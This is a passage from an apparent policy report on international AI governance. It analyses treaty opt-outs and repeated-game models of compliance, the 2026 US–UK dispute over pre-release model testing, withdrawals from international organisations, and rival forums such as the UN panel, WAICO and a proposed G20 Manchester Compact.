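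Getting governments to agree to such a treaty is also a problem. Tacit acceptance works in shipping because governments ratified a convention that contains it. According to the foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on institutional models for AI, formal treaty commitments were more likely to gain support when governments founded ICAO at the end of the Second World War.

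Opt-out procedures like those of ICAO and IMO can allow a stricter standard than consensus would. Suppose nine governments want developers to report incidents within 24 hours, and a tenth refuses any deadline shorter than 120. Under consensus all ten may end up with 120 hours, whereas an opt-out lets nine of them adopt 24. Governments could also opt out of any rule they find burdensome, but this is a small problem for test methods, because an institute gains little by rejecting the common protocol.

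The objection is much more serious for costly safeguards, because a country that opts out gains an advantage over those that comply. SOLAS deals with this by penalising refusal. If a government objects to an amendment, other parties no longer have to honour its ships' certificates on that subject. They must still honour them if the government only postpones the change for a year. France took the penalty seriously enough to enter a reservation against its use on French ships.

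i-law lists more than fifty sets of amendments to the 1974 convention up to 2018, and notes an individual country's objection or delay for only three of them. The United Kingdom objected to one, Egypt had a later starting date for another, and Panama had a temporary exemption from part of a third. This could mean that governments found refusal too costly. It could also mean that the committee avoided amendments which important shipping countries were likely to reject.

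Open refusal is easy to detect. In the earlier safeguards example, a country gains 2 by breaking the rule while the other complies, so a penalty of 3 is enough to deter it from opting out openly if the penalty is certain. But if inspectors catch only half of all secret violations, the expected penalty for cheating is 1.5, and the country still gains by cheating secretly. Punishing countries that opt out may therefore encourage them to accept the rule and secretly break it, unless there are also audits like ICAO's.

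The nearest equivalent in AI to refusing a ship's certificate would be to refuse market access to models from a country that rejects the safeguards. This might work against a country whose developers depend on foreign customers. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, since other countries may need the leading models more than the developers need those countries' business.

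## What breakdown costs and when a threat to leave is credible

A government that breaks a safeguards rule may lose foreign customers, and it also risks losing the agreement and the other members' restraint. This risk deters a government more if it cares more about the future. But caring about the future also gives a government a reason to hold out for better terms before it signs.

### Keeping a bargain round after round

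In the one-round safeguards game, both countries cheat, although both would do better if they complied. If they play the game every year, each can comply until the other cheats, then cheat forever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy (*Reputation and Repeated Games* gives the textbook version).

Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a country values next year's payoff relative to this year's. A payoff of 1 every year, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today. Let *T* be a country's payoff when it alone cheats, *R* its payoff when both countries comply, and *P* its payoff when both cheat.

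- Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*).
- Cheating now is worth *T* this year and *P* in every later year, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*).

Complying is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the safeguards game, *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, so *d* has to be at least 0.5. This means a country keeps the bargain if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, and breaks it otherwise.

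A government's *d* can be low because it is impatient or because it doubts the agreement will last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the mathematics is much the same if *d* is the probability that there will be another round. A patient government that sees only a 40% chance of the agreement surviving the next election has the same reason to cheat as an impatient one.

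In theory, if two countries know which round of an agreement is the last, both will cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. That makes good behaviour in the round before pointless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, real people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. A fixed expiry date is still a risk for a safeguards agreement if nobody expects the members to renew it.

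Slow detection also raises the minimum *d*. If a breach takes two years to detect, the cheat collects 5 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.71. If detection takes four years, *d* has to be at least 0.84. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* contains an equivalent condition, with the discount factor measured over the time it takes to detect cheating.

An uneven deal is harder to keep than an even one. Suppose Country 2's developers bear most of the burden of the safeguards, so that joint compliance is worth 4 to Country 1 and 2 to Country 2. Country 1 then complies at any *d* above 0.25, but Country 2 complies only if *d* is at least 0.75. Fearon adds that a weak state will accept a more lopsided deal than a strong state will, because having no deal hurts it more.

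The grim strategy would be dangerous in AI testing because two honest institutes can get different scores from the same model, and one false alarm would end the agreement for good. Tit for tat, a milder strategy that copies the other side's last move, has a similar weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two players both use it and each occasionally makes a mistake, their payoffs drift towards the average of all four payoffs, which is 2.25 here instead of 3. Players who let some apparent violations pass do better, as long as mistakes are rare. For governments, that would mean asking for an explanation before retaliating, which is easier in a body that meets regularly.

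### Why a long future can delay a deal

Fearon pointed out in 1998 that a long future can make an agreement harder to reach, because governments have to choose an agreement before they can keep it. If they expect it to last for decades, even slightly better terms matter a lot, so each government has more reason to wait for the other to give way. Most earlier theorists of cooperation had thought a long future helped, since it made promises easier to keep.

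The two countries with rival test protocols can illustrate this, using invented numbers. Once they settle, the country whose protocol wins gets 4 per round and the other gets 2. Until then, each loses *c* per round. In each round, both decide whether to concede, and a country that concedes gets 2 per round even if the other concedes at the same time.

Neither knows when the other will give way, so suppose each concedes with probability *p* in every round. Conceding now is worth 2/(1 − *d*). Holding out is worth 4/(1 − *d*) if the other concedes. If not, the country loses *c* and faces the same choice a round later. In equilibrium the two options must be worth the same, which gives

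*p* = (1 − *d*)(2 + *c*)/(4 − 2*d* + *c*(1 − *d*)).

| Discount factor *d* | Cost of deadlock per round *c* | Chance that a country concedes in a given round | Average rounds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 29% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9% | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 17% | 2.3 |

Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the average delay six times as long. The last two rows differ only in the cost of deadlock, so the drop in delay from 4.8 rounds to 2.3 is due to that cost.

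On average, each country ends up with exactly what it would have got by conceding at the start, because its losses during deadlock offset what it expected to gain by holding out. Making deadlock more harmful doesn't leave either country worse off on average, because each loses more per round but over fewer rounds. At least in this model, a forum that makes failure more harmful for everyone could therefore save its members time at no net loss.

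Judging by the second row, a moderately long future may suit AI standards best. When *d* is 0.6, the countries lose only about one round in choosing a protocol and can still sustain the safeguards bargain. They have less reason to fight over a test that evaluators expect to replace within a year or two than over one that might last twenty. This is another reason to keep the tests out of the treaty that contains the duty to test, and to give each test a review date.

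The example assumes that each side knows how much the other loses from deadlock, but Fearon also examined the case in which it doesn't. Suppose winning is worth 1 more per year than conceding, and both governments discount the future by 10% a year. Each loses between 1 and 2 a year by holding out rather than conceding, and only it knows the exact amount. A government that loses 1.2 a year should then hold out for about eleven years, and one that loses 1.8 for about fourteen months. Because losses grow with waiting, a long wait is convincing evidence that a government's yearly loss is low.

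The biggest simplification is that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can agree on something in between, and Fearon acknowledges that if they also know each other's position, the standard models predict immediate agreement. But with private information, long stand-offs remain possible even when many compromises are available.

Fearon's evidence comes partly from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Governments made the key concessions of its Kennedy Round in May 1967, just before the US administration's authority from Congress to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let three such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community waited for each other to back down on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks governments bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. But the trade regime also made failure more damaging, since each deadlock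 brought warnings in the business press that the whole system might collapse. These cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because trade rounds are also slow for other reasons: they are complicated, and governments need support at home. Fearon did not test the theory systematically, partly because a government's discount factor is so hard to measure.

In the 1950s the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed an early arms agreement because he believed the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has a similar reason to wait. A government that expects to fall behind may instead worry about whether an agreement will last. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley models parties whose bargaining strength changes over time, and predicts that they do worse when they are more likely to meet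 again. A party that will be weaker later can't rely on the stronger one to stick to today's terms, and it stands to lose more if they are likely to keep dealing with each other.

### What a government loses by leaving

The cost *c* in the example stands for several losses. All of them depend on the government's outside option, which is what it can get if it leaves.

A government that leaves may lose access to the other members' test results, incident reports and draft standards. This is a serious loss for a country with a small testing institute and few developers, but it matters much less to one that can test its own developers' models.

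Partners may respond by withholding something on another issue, such as a tariff cut. This works only if they can do without what they would get in return, and a government with a larger market can threaten to retaliate.

**Reputation.** Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that countries that leave international organisations tend to have worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence afterwards. Other states are also less likely to sign treaties with them or elect them to the UN Security Council. Some of this may reflect the quarrels that led to the exit rather than the exit itself. The Security Council finding also means little for the United States or China, which have permanent seats. Material losses, which the study measured for economic organisations, were small on average, partly because countries tend to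 leave organisations for which they have substitutes.

If a country's laws or its exporters' contracts refer to a standard, the standard still matters after the country leaves the body that writes it. The British standards body, BSI, stayed in CEN and CENELEC after the United Kingdom left the European Union. British exporters would have had to follow European standards anyway, and BSI would have had no vote on them if it had left the two organisations. A country with a large enough home market can instead rewrite its law and expect foreign suppliers to adapt.

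A good outside option makes an agreement harder to reach and harder to keep. If each country in the protocol dispute can get 1 per round by using its own protocol with a few friendly countries, *c* becomes −1. At *d* = 0.9, the average delay then doubles, from 4.8 rounds to 9.8. If the alternative is worth 2, neither country ever has a reason to concede.

The effect on safeguards is similar. If the collapse of the agreement leaves each country with a payoff of 2 instead of 1 because each has found other partners, the discount factor needed for compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If collapse instead damages trade between the two and leaves each with −1, a discount factor of 0.33 is enough.

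### When others believe a threat to leave

A government's threat to leave is credible if leaving is better for it than the deal it says it will refuse. Suppose Country 1 can get 3 per round outside the talks, and Country 2 can get nothing. Country 1 would rather leave than accept protocol B, which is worth 2 to it. Country 2 knows this and should accept protocol A at once, since A is worth 2 to it and it gets nothing if the talks fail. If Country 1 could get only 1 outside, Country 2 could reasonably disbelieve the threat.

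When only one side has a tolerable alternative to a deal, that can therefore speed up agreement, but on that side's terms. Talks are more likely to drag on when both sides have one.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, argue that countries usually leave an organisation as a last attempt to change it, not because they want to be rid of it. They counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, only three or four a year across all countries and organisations. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Roughly half of those that do leave later return.

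In 2018 President Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay each other to deliver foreign mail. American officials thought the rates favoured Chinese shippers. The members agreed to changes that lowered American costs, and Trump dropped the threat before the waiting period for leaving ended. The threat was credible because the United States could set its own charges outside the union, while other countries would still need their parcels delivered in the United States.

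Trump's threat to leave the NATO military alliance that year is harder to judge. Other members sped up their plans to spend 2% of national income on defence, but they had already agreed to that target in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

The 90% figure doesn't show how often threats succeed. A government may drop a threat because it got what it wanted, or because it was bluffing. Other members stop believing a government that bluffs often. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, so both sides usually have time to find out whether a threat is serious.

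A government that holds out also risks the others making an agreement without it. Fearon cites the European Community's talks on its internal market in the 1980s, when France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Such a threat works only against a member the others can do without, and they cannot do without the United States in an agreement to limit advanced models.

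### The AI summits and the refusal in Paris

The AI summits have no members, so a government can decline to sign a text without withdrawing from anything. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The next summit was in Seoul in May 2024.

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

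Refusing to sign the Paris declaration did little harm to the United States or the UK. British campaigners said it had damaged the UK's reputation as a leader on AI safety. But both governments stayed in the network of AI institutes, which the UK went on to coordinate, and both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The other governments lost more, because they had wanted the United States, which has most of the leading developers, to sign.

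Refusing to sign would probably have hurt the United States and Britain more if the statement had committed signatories to share something they could withhold from non-signatories, such as test results. But that commitment would also have made agreement harder. Fearon expects governments to sign vague texts when they don't think they can enforce precise ones, and holding out for better wording then makes little sense. The American refusal looks more like a public statement of policy than a bargaining move. The British refusal is harder to describe that way, because the government complained partly that the text did too little.

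### Britain's access to unreleased models

In September 2026 the White House used its control over access much more directly when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported the request on 24 September, citing Politico. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg.

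The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. The official said this was the government's policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

The British institute tested developers' models under voluntary arrangements, so it had always depended on their goodwill. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a White House request left OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between holding back a model and annoying the administration. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government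 to extend access to international partners as soon as possible.

Britain's immediate loss was limited. Its institute missed one of the most capable models, although its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The longer-term risk was greater. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was offering the institute to other governments as a leading player in AI safety, and it can't fill that role if it sees new models after everyone else. The developers lost an outside check on their work. The United States lost little that was easy to measure, since it could test the models itself.

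On 11 October, Courtney Rozen of Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that Washington had dropped the request. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. The dispute had been public for seventeen days.

Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to his lobbying. He had an obvious interest in that explanation. The White House may also have got what it wanted, since it had asked only for a delay while it reviewed the models. Neither Rozen nor NDTV Profit mentions any British concession in return.

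Britain regained its access through its relationship with Washington rather than through a forum. Both countries belonged to the network of AI institutes, but its members had agreed on how to test models and not on who may see them, so there was no rule against Washington withholding access and no penalty for doing so. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

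If members exchanged access under an agreement, they could have something real to lose from a breakdown. For example, an American developer might submit a model to the British institute in return for recognition of the results in all ten members' markets. If Washington then cut off access, American developers would have to repeat the tests elsewhere and would have reason to complain.

### American withdrawals since 2025

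The Trump administration has left, or announced that it would leave, far more international bodies than any previous government. It announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025. The next month the president ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) note in *Exit from International Organizations*. In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

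The list makes the break look larger than it was. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of these on the list, including groups for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Most of the other non-UN entries were looser forums, funds and programmes. A few entries, such as the United Nations University, have no member states. The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes, and in the OECD. It mostly left bodies where it had little influence and little to lose, as the theory would predict.

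The United States lost its vote on global health rules when it left the WHO. The organisation lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Yet the remaining members finished a pandemic agreement in the spring of 2025, after more than three years of talks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest the members might not have reached agreement if the United States had taken part. That is plausible, but the members left one of the hardest subjects, the sharing of dangerous pathogens and of the vaccines developed from them, for a later annex.

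The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in 2018, so it was absent in November 2021 when the members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It returned in 2023, partly because it did not want China to shape global standards in its absence. It has since announced another exit, effective 31 December 2026. UNESCO will lose about 8% of its budget, and the United States will again have no vote if the members revise the recommendation. Because the recommendation isn't binding, American developers can ignore it unless other countries write it into law.

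A large member's departure can encourage others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one country's exit doesn't usually end an organisation, but that the risk is higher if a founding member leaves. The United States is a founding member of the network of AI institutes, but their findings cover formal organisations and may not apply to a network without a treaty. The other nine members might find it easier to agree on a text without the United States, as health ministers perhaps did. But they would still need American permission, or at least tolerance, to test most of the models the text covered.

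## Power, rival forums and the choice of venue

Washington could cut off British testing because the leading developers are American, and it could restore access for the same reason. The rules of the network of AI institutes made no difference either time. Some scholars think international bodies generally work this way, with powerful states making the decisions and the bodies recording them.

### Whether regimes only reflect power

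Susan Strange argued in *Cave! hic dragones* (1982), which appeared in the same journal issue as Krasner's and Keohane's articles, that the word "regime" made international arrangements sound more solid than they were. In her view, an arrangement rests on a bargain between states and is easily upset when their bargaining power or their view of their interests changes. The post-war monetary system fits this description. Governments fixed their exchange rates to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange their dollars for gold. In August 1971 President Nixon broke the promise because it had become too expensive, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating.

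John Mearsheimer went further in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that no authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own security and can't be sure what the others intend. The most powerful states therefore set up institutions that preserve or increase their share of power, and they obey the rules only while doing so suits them. On this view, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO was merely the means by which the United States managed one side of that balance.

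Realists, as scholars of this school are called, need only claim that AI forums work as well as the leading states want them to, so they can accept that the forums have some use. The network of AI institutes wrote guidance on testing, which required the United States to give up almost nothing, but no rule on access to models, which would have required it to give up some control. Anyone who cites the guidance as a success for the network has to show that it made some government do something it would otherwise have avoided.

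Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that powerful states shape institutions, but pointed out that governments invest a lot of money and effort in them, which would be odd if institutions had no effect. States design an institution for the effects they expect from it, so a powerful state's influence on the design doesn't prove that the design is irrelevant. Keohane and Martin also thought institutions could help states that worry about relative gains by showing them how the gains are divided.

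Keohane and Martin's point about investment is not conclusive, because a powerful state might pay for an organisation mainly to make its own decisions look respectable. To test the two views, researchers need cases in which power and rules vary independently. If the balance of power shifts and a burdensome rule survives for years, the rule is probably influencing what states do. If two groups of states have much the same power and interests but only one has a standing body, a difference in what they agree on would support Keohane and Martin's view.

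NATO comes close to such a test, but both sides can cite the result as support. Mearsheimer wrote that with the Cold War over, the alliance would have to disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power. NATO survived and took in new members, which suggests that institutions last. But the United States was still by far its strongest member and still wanted the alliance, so power could also explain its survival.

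The objection applies unevenly to AI standards, as the earlier examples show. Suppose Country 1 was stronger when the two countries chose test protocol A. Ten years later, Country 2 is stronger, but its staff now know protocol A. The protocol is worth 4 to each country, and switching to B would leave each 2 worse off, so Country 2 has no reason to change the rule. Under an agreement on costly safeguards, by contrast, a country whose position improves has a new reason to leave, because the agreement's collapse would hurt it less.

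A common test method should therefore survive a shift in power better than a threshold would. But AI tests quickly stop being useful, and each replacement gives the strongest country at the time another chance to impose its preferences.

### Influence through early information

Krasner concluded that national power settled disputes over global communications. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli give a different explanation for other technical standards. They studied ISO and IEC, which together issue about 85% of international product standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London that writes rules for company accounts.

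In these bodies, experts settle most of a standard's content while the standard is still a rough draft. A national body that first objects at the ballot can at best block a text that others have written. Influence therefore goes to those who hear of a project early and arrive with an agreed position. Whether a company can do this depends partly on how its country organises standard-setting. In Germany, a single national body, DIN, collects industry's views and takes them to ISO. In the United States, several hundred private organisations write standards, often in competition, and the institute that represents the country at ISO has little authority over them. As a result, even an American company that dominates its market can learn of an ISO project too late to shape the draft.

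Büthe and Mattli tested this by surveying companies in the United States and Europe, once on product standards and once on accounting. They asked how early companies learned of international proposals, how much they took part and whether they managed to change the result. In product standards, American companies were at a disadvantage to European companies, whose national systems fitted ISO and IEC better. In accounting, American companies had the advantage. The United States has one main body for accounting standards, and its securities regulator backs that body's rules, whereas standard-setting in much of continental Europe was more scattered. If market size determined influence, American companies should have done well in both fields.

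This reversal is persuasive because the same country was weak in one field and strong in the other. But New York has one of the world's largest capital markets, so American power may explain part of the result in accounting. The surveys also measured influence as companies perceived it, which may differ from what changed in the texts.

In AI testing, the United States doesn't have its usual disadvantage, because one federal agency, NIST, runs both its AI consortium and its AI institute. Britain also influenced the network's best-practice document, although it has far fewer leading developers. A smaller member such as Kenya may benefit more from having a few specialists who can comment on a first draft than from having a vote on the final version.

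China's wireless security standard, WAPI, shows how much a country with a large market can achieve without early influence. In 2003 China announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of a few Chinese companies to get the encryption. The United States objected at cabinet level, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

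China then submitted WAPI to the joint committee of ISO and IEC. An international standard would have been easier to defend under the World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers. But engineers at the IEEE, the professional association that develops the standards used in Wi-Fi, had already finished a rival security standard and submitted it to the same committee. In March 2006 the national bodies approved the IEEE's text and rejected China's. China complained that the process was unfair but failed to get the result overturned.

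China still got some of what it wanted at home. From 2009 its regulator approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China that year had no Wi-Fi, but Apple supported WAPI in a later version. A realist can point to the trade pressure that stopped the original requirement and to the market that later led Apple to support WAPI. Neither explains the vote, in which China's size didn't make up for a late start and an encryption method that outsiders could not fully examine.

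### When several forums cover one subject

Wi-Fi security could be negotiated in more than one body, and so can most subjects that matter to several ministries. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a set of partly overlapping bodies on one subject, none of which ranks above the others. They studied plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that breeders use. Countries with large biotechnology industries wanted strong intellectual property rights and found them in the World Trade Organization. Countries rich in wild plants preferred the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognised their rights over plants on their territory. Each side could cite an agreement that favoured it, and no higher body could decide which one prevailed.

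Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the desired result. In 2019, for example, the Chinese company Huawei and its partners took "New IP", a proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocol, to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are governments. Opponents said it belonged in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers from companies do most of the work. Both sides knew that the choice of venue would greatly affect the proposal's chances.

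Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that such fragmentation benefits powerful states. These states prefer many narrow agreements to one broad one, one-off negotiations to permanent bodies, and secretariats and courts with little independence. If weaker states gain influence in a forum, powerful ones can move the subject elsewhere. Suppose a leading state wants twenty small countries to use its incident-reporting form, and they want its test results. In a forum that covered both subjects, the small countries could refuse to use the form until they got the results. If the leading state takes the form to a body that deals only with reporting, they lose that leverage. Small countries also can't afford to send specialists to every meeting.

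Rival forums can make agreement harder, even between equally powerful countries, because a country negotiating in one forum can turn to another instead. If a second forum adopted protocol B, for example, Country 2 would have partners to work with while it held out, which would prolong the dispute.

*Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares a single AI organisation with many separate forums. A single organisation would have more political weight, and small countries would need less travel and fewer staff to take part. But governments would need years to found it and might have to weaken its rules to get everyone to join. If it were badly designed, it could also be hard to replace. Separate forums can try different approaches, and if one stalls, another can carry on. The paper concludes that a central body could be better than many separate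 ones, but only if governments designed it well.

AI already has a regime complex. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an inventory of more than a hundred institutions, which are concentrated in Europe and barely differ in what they do. This lack of specialisation is worrying because, if forums do the same job for different groups of governments, each group can keep its own approach. Several forums can help if they divide the work, with one writing test methods, another assessing evidence and a third negotiating duties.

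*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) called for a framework centred on the United Nations to counter fragmentation. The report, written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, also listed China's plan for a new AI organisation among the contributions to global governance. The two positions are compatible only if the new organisation feeds its work into the UN.

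### Three new places to negotiate

Governments added or proposed three more venues in 2026. By the end of November, none of them had adopted a safety standard.

| Venue | Members | Mandate | Results by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue** | 40 researchers on the panel; the Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members | Assess the evidence and discuss policy | A first assessment and a two-day meeting |
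| **WAICO** | 38 signatories | Build AI capacity, match suppliers with users and support the UN | A founding agreement, which members are still ratifying |
| **UK plan for the G20** | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Four proposed safeguards from the British government |

#### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The scientific panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Delegates had less than a week to absorb the evidence. Finlay, who helped lead the session on safe and trustworthy AI, describes the Dialogue as the way to turn the panel's findings into direction for policymakers. Her measure of success was a shared commitment to building scientific consensus, which is much weaker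 than a binding rule for developers.

Many governments came to the forum for reasons other than safety. Iran's five proposals included a regional academy to train AI specialists, a joint fund for start-ups and a digital free zone. A forum of 193 states has to make room for such requests, which leaves less time for testing and incident reports. It also has little American support. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

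The panel could still make agreement easier elsewhere. Finlay suggests linking it with the AI institutes to define what evaluators should measure and how. China is outside the institutes' network but takes part in the UN, so researchers could discuss test methods at the UN without either government having to join the other's group. The panel can't settle who must run the tests or what happens after a bad result.

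#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's founding agreement sets up a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. In August, SESEC listed 37 members, none of which belongs to the OECD. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

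Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made three predictions a month before the signing. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, to set no political conditions for entry, and to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. The early evidence supports all three. Tehran Times describes the agreement as open to countries whatever their political system or values, and of the countries on SESEC's list, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the Global Partnership. The predictions were fairly safe, though, because China had already presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries.

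Guey and colleagues also scored fifteen AI bodies and agreements. Each score is the emphasis placed on sovereignty, development and openness minus the emphasis placed on rights and safety. WAICO's proposed design scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, the network of AI institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. Nobody outside the team checked whether other readers would give the same scores, and the formula treats safety and development as opposites, although a country can want both. The scores still show fairly well what each body regards as its main purpose.

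It is less clear whether WAICO will write standards. In 2025 the Chinese official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would start with technical and ethical guidelines, as reported in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026, the Foreign Ministry was emphasising practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to a Xinhua report on China's ratification. Training engineers in Zambia or Laos does not detract from talks on testing, and may eventually give those countries the specialists they need to take part.

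If WAICO starts writing test methods, it could become the second forum in the protocol dispute. SESEC says WAICO members may in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. Kenya would be among the first to notice a conflict, because it belongs to both WAICO and, according to the UK government's list of members, the network of AI institutes. Kenya could also pass drafts between the two bodies if both were willing to consider them.

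China supports several forums for AI governance at once. Its ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the South China Morning Post. The Foreign Ministry wants the UN to have the central role, but it has also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). That dialogue may take up the most dangerous subjects. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

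The two strongest states have reserved the hardest questions for bilateral talks, which fits the pattern Benvenisti and Downs describe. There is also a more innocent explanation. The two governments watch each other most closely, and other countries could do little to make either of them accept a limit on its own models.

#### Britain's plan for the G20

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he gave members of parliament the outline of a Manchester Compact, which he wants leaders to agree on at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists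 four safeguards:

- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

The second safeguard could lead to a reporting duty and the third to common test methods. None of the four specifies a test result that would oblige a developer to act, so the outline lacks the most contentious kind of standard.

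The G20 has the advantage of including members of both groups: eight of the ten members of the AI institutes' network and five WAICO members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa). The UN includes all of them too, but with about 170 other governments. The G20 is small enough for its members to exchange concessions, and it covers finance and trade as well as AI. A finance ministry that cares little about test protocols may care about the other issues being negotiated.

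Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Those groups had help from existing institutions that an AI group would lack. The Basel Committee already wrote international rules for banks, and in 2009 the G20 turned an existing group of financial regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Governments had also just seen banks fail, and no large country stood to gain from another crisis.

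The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so it would again have to hand the detailed work to another body. The Financial Stability Board could take the part that concerns banks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England, and he called in November for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The network of AI institutes has more expertise in testing models for hacking or biological skills, but China might reject methods from a network it can't join. ISO/IEC has both American and Chinese members but works more slowly.

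Britain is trying to set out its proposals early. Its AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, almost a year ahead of the Manchester summit. If Büthe and Mattli are right, this could give Britain more influence than its share of the AI industry would suggest. But an early draft helps only if other countries are prepared to negotiate, and LBC noted that President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". G20 leaders act by consensus, so the United States could keep any duty it dislikes out of the Manchester Compact without leaving the G20 or giving up anything else there.

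## Agreeing on evaluation thresholds

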